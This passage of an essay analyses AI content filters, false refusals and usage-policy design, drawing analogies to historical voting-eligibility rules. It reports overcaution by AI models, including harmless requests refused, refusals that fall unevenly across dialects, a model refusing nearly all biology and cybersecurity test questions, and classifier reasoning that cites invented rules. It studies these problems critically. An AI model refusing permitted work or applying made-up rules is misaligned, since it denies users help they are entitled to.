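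Anthropic has also accepted commercial costs for the sake of its filters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. The company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, a separate decision made mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

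The pause is good evidence that Anthropic takes missed misuse seriously, since delaying a product costs money, but it does not measure how much harm the filters would have missed. It also shows that, instead of refusing more requests, a company can delay a model until its classifier separates dangerous requests from harmless ones well enough. The delay spares users false refusals, but none of them can use the new model in the meantime.

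This reasoning does not carry over easily to hateful, sexual or political content. Amodei's examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anyone can write a cruel post about Canadians without help, so a model that writes one adds little to what its user could already do. A comic speech by an imaginary senator or a love scene in a novel adds even less. If wrongly answering such requests is at most a few times as bad as wrongly refusing them, the filter should let through those that are probably harmless, because the justification for the weapons threshold does not apply to them.

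Some speech categories are exceptions. Sexual material about children is harmful enough to justify great caution. Election deception can also do serious damage when someone produces a million messages, but most of that damage comes from the volume and the fake accounts. A company can look for those across an account's activity, which is more accurate than refusing a single email asking people to vote on Tuesday.

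Companies rarely disclose their thresholds for each category, so outsiders cannot tell how far they already make these distinctions. For each difference, the table lists the cases where voting law is the worst guide to AI enforcement and the cases where it is the best.

| Difference | Poorest guide | Best guide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The conventions of 1890 and 1901 | California's clerks in 1972 |
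| What the person loses | One answer that a rival will give | A whole account, or a public service |
| Past or present conduct | A question the user can reword | Flags that build up on an account |
| Number of decision-makers | Alabama's 67 boards | Mississippi's statewide opinion on "theft" |
| Reasons | A published court judgment | A registrar's unexplained refusal |
| Evasion | The details of how a filter detects misuse | The meaning of a published ban |
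| Cost of a mistake | Help with weapons | Insults, satire and love scenes |

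## Repairs that could carry over to AI usage policies

States and courts repaired voting rules by listing the disqualifying crimes, publishing rulings, giving decisions to one office, reading broad words narrowly and hearing appeals. Each repair has a rough AI counterpart. Researchers have tested several of these counterparts, but mostly for how accurately or consistently a model applies a rule, and rarely for whether they change which users it refuses.

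### A ban rewritten by its elements

Alabama listed its disqualifying felonies, and Judge Gibney made Virginia compare crimes by their elements. An AI company could define a prohibited use in the same way. Suppose its policy says only "Do not create hateful content." An invented replacement bans a text if both of these are true:

1. It is about people as members of a group defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation.
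2. It calls for violence against them, argues that they should lose rights or services that other people have, or describes them as less than human.

The new rule makes an exception for fiction, teaching, reporting and criticism, as long as the text itself makes its purpose plain. It also includes a borderline example, allowing a bigot's lines in a scene but not a bigoted speech with nothing to mark it as fiction.

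| Request | "Do not create hateful content" | The rewritten ban |
|---|---|---|
| A wedding toast to "my queer family" | Should be allowed, but a labeller or filter may react to "queer" | Allowed, because the second element is missing |
| A speech by a delegate to Alabama's 1901 convention, for a history class to analyse | Unclear | Allowed if the text has a heading or notes that mark it as a class exercise |
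| A post arguing that people who left school at 14 should not vote | Unclear | Allowed, because the first element does not include education |

The rewritten ban resolves all three cases. For the history class, a model does not have to guess whether the user is really a teacher, because the exception depends on the text. But anyone can delete the heading and post the speech.

The third answer is clear but open to objection, because a precise list can still contain a proxy or leave room for one. Southern states once used literacy tests to exclude Black voters, so someone could write about schooling and mean race, and the rewritten ban would allow the post. Adding education to the first element would block that post, but it would also block a serious essay on whether voters should have to pass a test.

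Some evidence suggests that models apply more detailed policies more accurately. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches the web and drafts a moderation policy from a short description of the subject. Two small models classified content more accurately with these drafts than with a bare definition or a set of examples. In several subjects, they did about as well as with expert-written policies. This supports adding detail to policies, but does not show that the detail should take the form of elements.

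OpenAI narrowed an over-broad ban by leaving more to its models' judgment, unlike Alabama, which reduced vagueness by leaving less to registrars' judgment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI's models used to refuse any request that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", which means that an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model can now describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. The new rule is narrower but probably vaguer, since people can disagree about what "materially" means.

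### Rules of interpretation

Courts also make broad words more predictable by following shared rules for reading them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could do the same. It asked five models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

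They measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of judges who think an answer complies,

entropy = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

The score is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of four to one scores 0.72.

He and colleagues first told the judges how to read the principles, without changing the principles themselves. They adapted twelve reading strategies from the rules courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or following the rule's purpose. They tested these strategies with 5,000 conversations on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instructions, but the best strategy varied by principle.

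Without instructions, the models usually interpreted principles broadly, which could make a vague ban over-broad in practice. But most of them interpreted a principle against toxicity and racism narrowly. A company that wants a particular interpretation therefore has to specify it for each rule.

The second experiment changed the text of the principles. In each of up to ten rounds, a small model proposed ten rewrites of a principle, a larger model judged conversations under each rewrite using all twelve strategies, and the program kept the rewrite with the least disagreement. He and colleagues also trained a model to write revisions, with a reward for staying close to the original. The table gives the best revision of each of five principles, in shortened form, with its average entropy on the 5,000 conversations.

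| Original: an answer must | Revised: an answer must | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
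| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements, and the first three are easy to explain. A literal reader might think a pancake recipe breaks the original principle because it does not oppose torture. The revision removes that doubt, since the recipe plainly does not condone torture. Most of the seven people who compared the texts saw no substantial change in meaning, but the revision requires less, because opposing torture is more demanding than not condoning it.

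The last two revisions are less convincing, because "global risks" is hardly clearer than "overall threats". A pancake recipe does nothing to reduce global risks, so all twelve judges might agree that it breaks the revised principle. That would count as a success under entropy, which measures only how much the judges agree. Consistency, as He and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee the result the drafter wanted. The twelve judges were also a single model given twelve sets of instructions, so the gain in agreement might be smaller across different models.

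This method could favour a proxy. A rule that bans every message containing the word "queer" would score close to zero, because nobody could disagree about when it applies. A company that rewrites its rules to reduce disagreement would need a separate test of whom the new wording affects.

### Libraries of decided cases

A company can also keep a library of past decisions and treat new messages like the old ones they resemble. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. It summarises a new post and finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000. It then counts the label of each post that is similar enough as a vote. If none is similar enough, it sends the new post to a person.

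Staff change the policy by relabelling the affected cases, without changing the models. Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk, and set aside 5,000 for testing. A policy revision then changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000. On average, the system correctly identified 83.9% of the test posts at each level before the revision and 82.8% after it. A model trained on labelled posts in the usual way fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

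If the changes were spread evenly, staff would have had to relabel about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases. Even with the corrected labels, the system failed to clear 12% of the safe posts. On a service where violations are rare, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

The library also differs from legal precedent because a later court can ask whether the reasons for an old decision apply to a new case. Lu and colleagues' system stores the reasons so that staff can check them, but only the similarity of the posts counts in the vote. If moderators once wrongly labelled harmless posts in a dialect as hostile, new posts in that dialect could match them and receive the same label. Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases can multiply such an error, and that a label can win votes because the library contains too many examples of it.

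### Classifiers that read the policy

In Mississippi and Virginia, one office interpreted the rule for every county. The closest AI counterpart is a classifier that reads the written policy each time it classifies a message. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A developer supplies a policy and a message, and the model produces written reasoning before it labels the message.

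OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models labelled a text correctly under several policies at once. The 120b model succeeded 46.3% of the time, slightly more than the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

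OpenAI describes two main weaknesses of its policy-reading model. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reading a policy for every message is slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose which messages the model checks. The model can clear a harmless message that a smaller classifier flagged because of the message's dialect, but a harmful message that the classifier missed may never reach it. The model's written reasoning can also include invented rules, so a company should not simply send it to a user as the reason for a decision.

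Models also have trouble applying detailed policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with its own policy, and asked which rules each conversation broke. In the first version of each policy, every rule applied on its own. The second version added exceptions and extra conditions, which brought the average to 29 rules per policy. The table shows how often two models identified exactly the rules that were broken.

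| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | The same, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 51.5% |

Exceptions make the rewritten ban on hate fair to a history class, but the smaller model could barely apply them when it had to read the whole policy. Its performance recovered when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context. A company should therefore put each exception beside the rule it changes. Checking one rule at a time takes about 29 checks for each conversation instead of one. Both models have successors, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the drop.

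GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to the words alone and mistook a view that the chatbot had only reported, or had denied, for the chatbot's own. A classifier that made the same mistake would block the history class's speech no matter how carefully the company had drafted the exception.

A better-written policy may also fail to improve decisions, because a classifier may ignore it and use what it learned in training. *LPG* (2026) notes that models left to reason freely tend to skim the policy and rely on older ideas of what is safe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that image classifiers often recognised risky content but did not reliably apply changed rules about it. Similarly, after *Otsuka*, California's clerks kept refusing to register people simply because they had felony convictions.

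### Safer answers in place of refusals

Mosk saved California's exclusion in *Otsuka* by reading it narrowly. A model can similarly answer only the safe part of a doubtful request. Yuan and colleagues call such answers "safe completions" and describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce them.

During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. Suppose a full answer to a doubtful question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. An answer can also earn helpfulness points by explaining a refusal or suggesting an alternative.

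To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training. It tested them on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts that could have a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on prompts about illegal activity. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's.

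GPT-5 also did better than o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer about biological risks, graders rated the potential harm moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the models differed in many other ways, so the smaller experiment is better evidence for the method.

In that experiment, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, and only slightly on harmless ones. Part of the large gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score, so a refusal that adds some general advice scores higher even if the user still doesn't get what she asked for. The results are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI improved its refusals than that it refused fewer harmless requests.

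A partial answer can also hide a false refusal. If a nurse asks for the lethal dose of a painkiller and gets general advice on overdoses, a company that counts only open refusals will record no error. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive help, which makes it easier for the nurse to see that the model has refused her request.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model can apply a "more conservative" refusal boundary to people flagged as potentially high risk, refusing more requests that have both good and bad uses. This is sensible if the flags are accurate. If a classifier wrongly flags one group more often than others, members of that group will also get more cautious answers to their later questions.

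### Reporting false refusals by group

More precise wording, better classifiers and partial answers can all leave a proxy in place. A company has to compare results between groups to find one. AI companies publish long reports, known as system cards, on new models, but these include little about such comparisons.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 "rarely over-refused benign requests" on sensitive topics. It also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters wrongly block fewer uses than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The summary does not break down either result by group. The card's section on bias covers political balance, elections and a test called BBQ, and none of the headings in its more than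 200 pages mentions refusals by dialect or identity.

BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. OpenAI also used it to test gpt-oss-safeguard, and the larger model answered 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly. But a model can avoid stereotypes in its answers and still flag harmless messages in African American English more often than other harmless messages. These classifiers are built to flag messages, yet OpenAI's report on them doesn't include false-flag rates by group.

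An overall refusal rate can look low while people in one field are refused almost every time. Anthropic's own average for Fable 5 was under 5% of sessions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model passed about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Vals AI, another tester, reported that it refused nearly all of their biology and cybersecurity questions.

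A company could measure gaps between dialects without knowing any user's race. It could pay native speakers to write 1,000 harmless requests in each of two dialects, then compare how often its model refuses them. If the model refused 1% of one set and 3% of the other, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 such tests. The main costs would be paying the writers and having experts confirm that the policy allows each request. After publishing the result, the company could no longer claim not to know about the gap, though the filter would still need repair.

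### Notice, reasons and appeal

Users now get some notice when a filter intervenes. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Fable 5 explicitly notifies users when its cybersecurity and biology filters trigger. Anthropic had hidden its safeguard against frontier AI development but changed this after complaints, and now describes a safeguard that passes the request to an Opus model.

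The hidden version of the filter affected only 0.03% of queries. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that it did wider damage because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. Telling users when the filter has acted therefore also helps people it never affected, because they can rule it out as the cause of an odd answer.

Notice alone lets a user rephrase her request or go elsewhere. To contest the decision, she also needs to know which part of the policy she allegedly broke. With the rewritten ban on hate, a company could name the element it thought was present without revealing how its filter detects it.

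Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to explain why it has removed something or suspended an account for breaking its terms. Article 20 covers online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. They must accept complaints for at least six months and cannot leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. Neither article covers search engines as such.

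On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "Very Large Online Search Engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the risk assessment might also cover ordinary chat as a "related system", but this remains unsettled.

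The designation therefore does not by itself give a refused user a right to reasons or an appeal. She might have a stronger claim if OpenAI closed her account and a regulator treated ChatGPT as a hosting service because it stores her conversations. A refused prompt fits Article 17 less well, because OpenAI has not removed anything she posted.

The new duties could do more to reveal unequal treatment. They include independent audits, and they will let approved researchers request data to study risks across the whole service. A researcher could ask how often the system blocks harmless requests in different languages or dialects, although the act does not require OpenAI to publish that figure.

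Human review of account closures need not be very expensive. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. If 5% of those users had appealed and each appeal had taken ten minutes to review, the reviews would have taken about 12,000 hours, or six months for a dozen full-time staff. Reviewing every refused message would cost far more, so a company might review only a sample.

A library of decided cases could let one user's successful appeal help others. The company could add each successful appeal with its corrected label, which would make similar messages from people who never appealed more likely to get through.

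Appeals correct only mistakes in applying a rule. If a novelist's love scene falls under Anthropic's ban on depicting sex acts, a careful reviewer would have to reject her appeal, even if she had received prompt notice and a clear reason.
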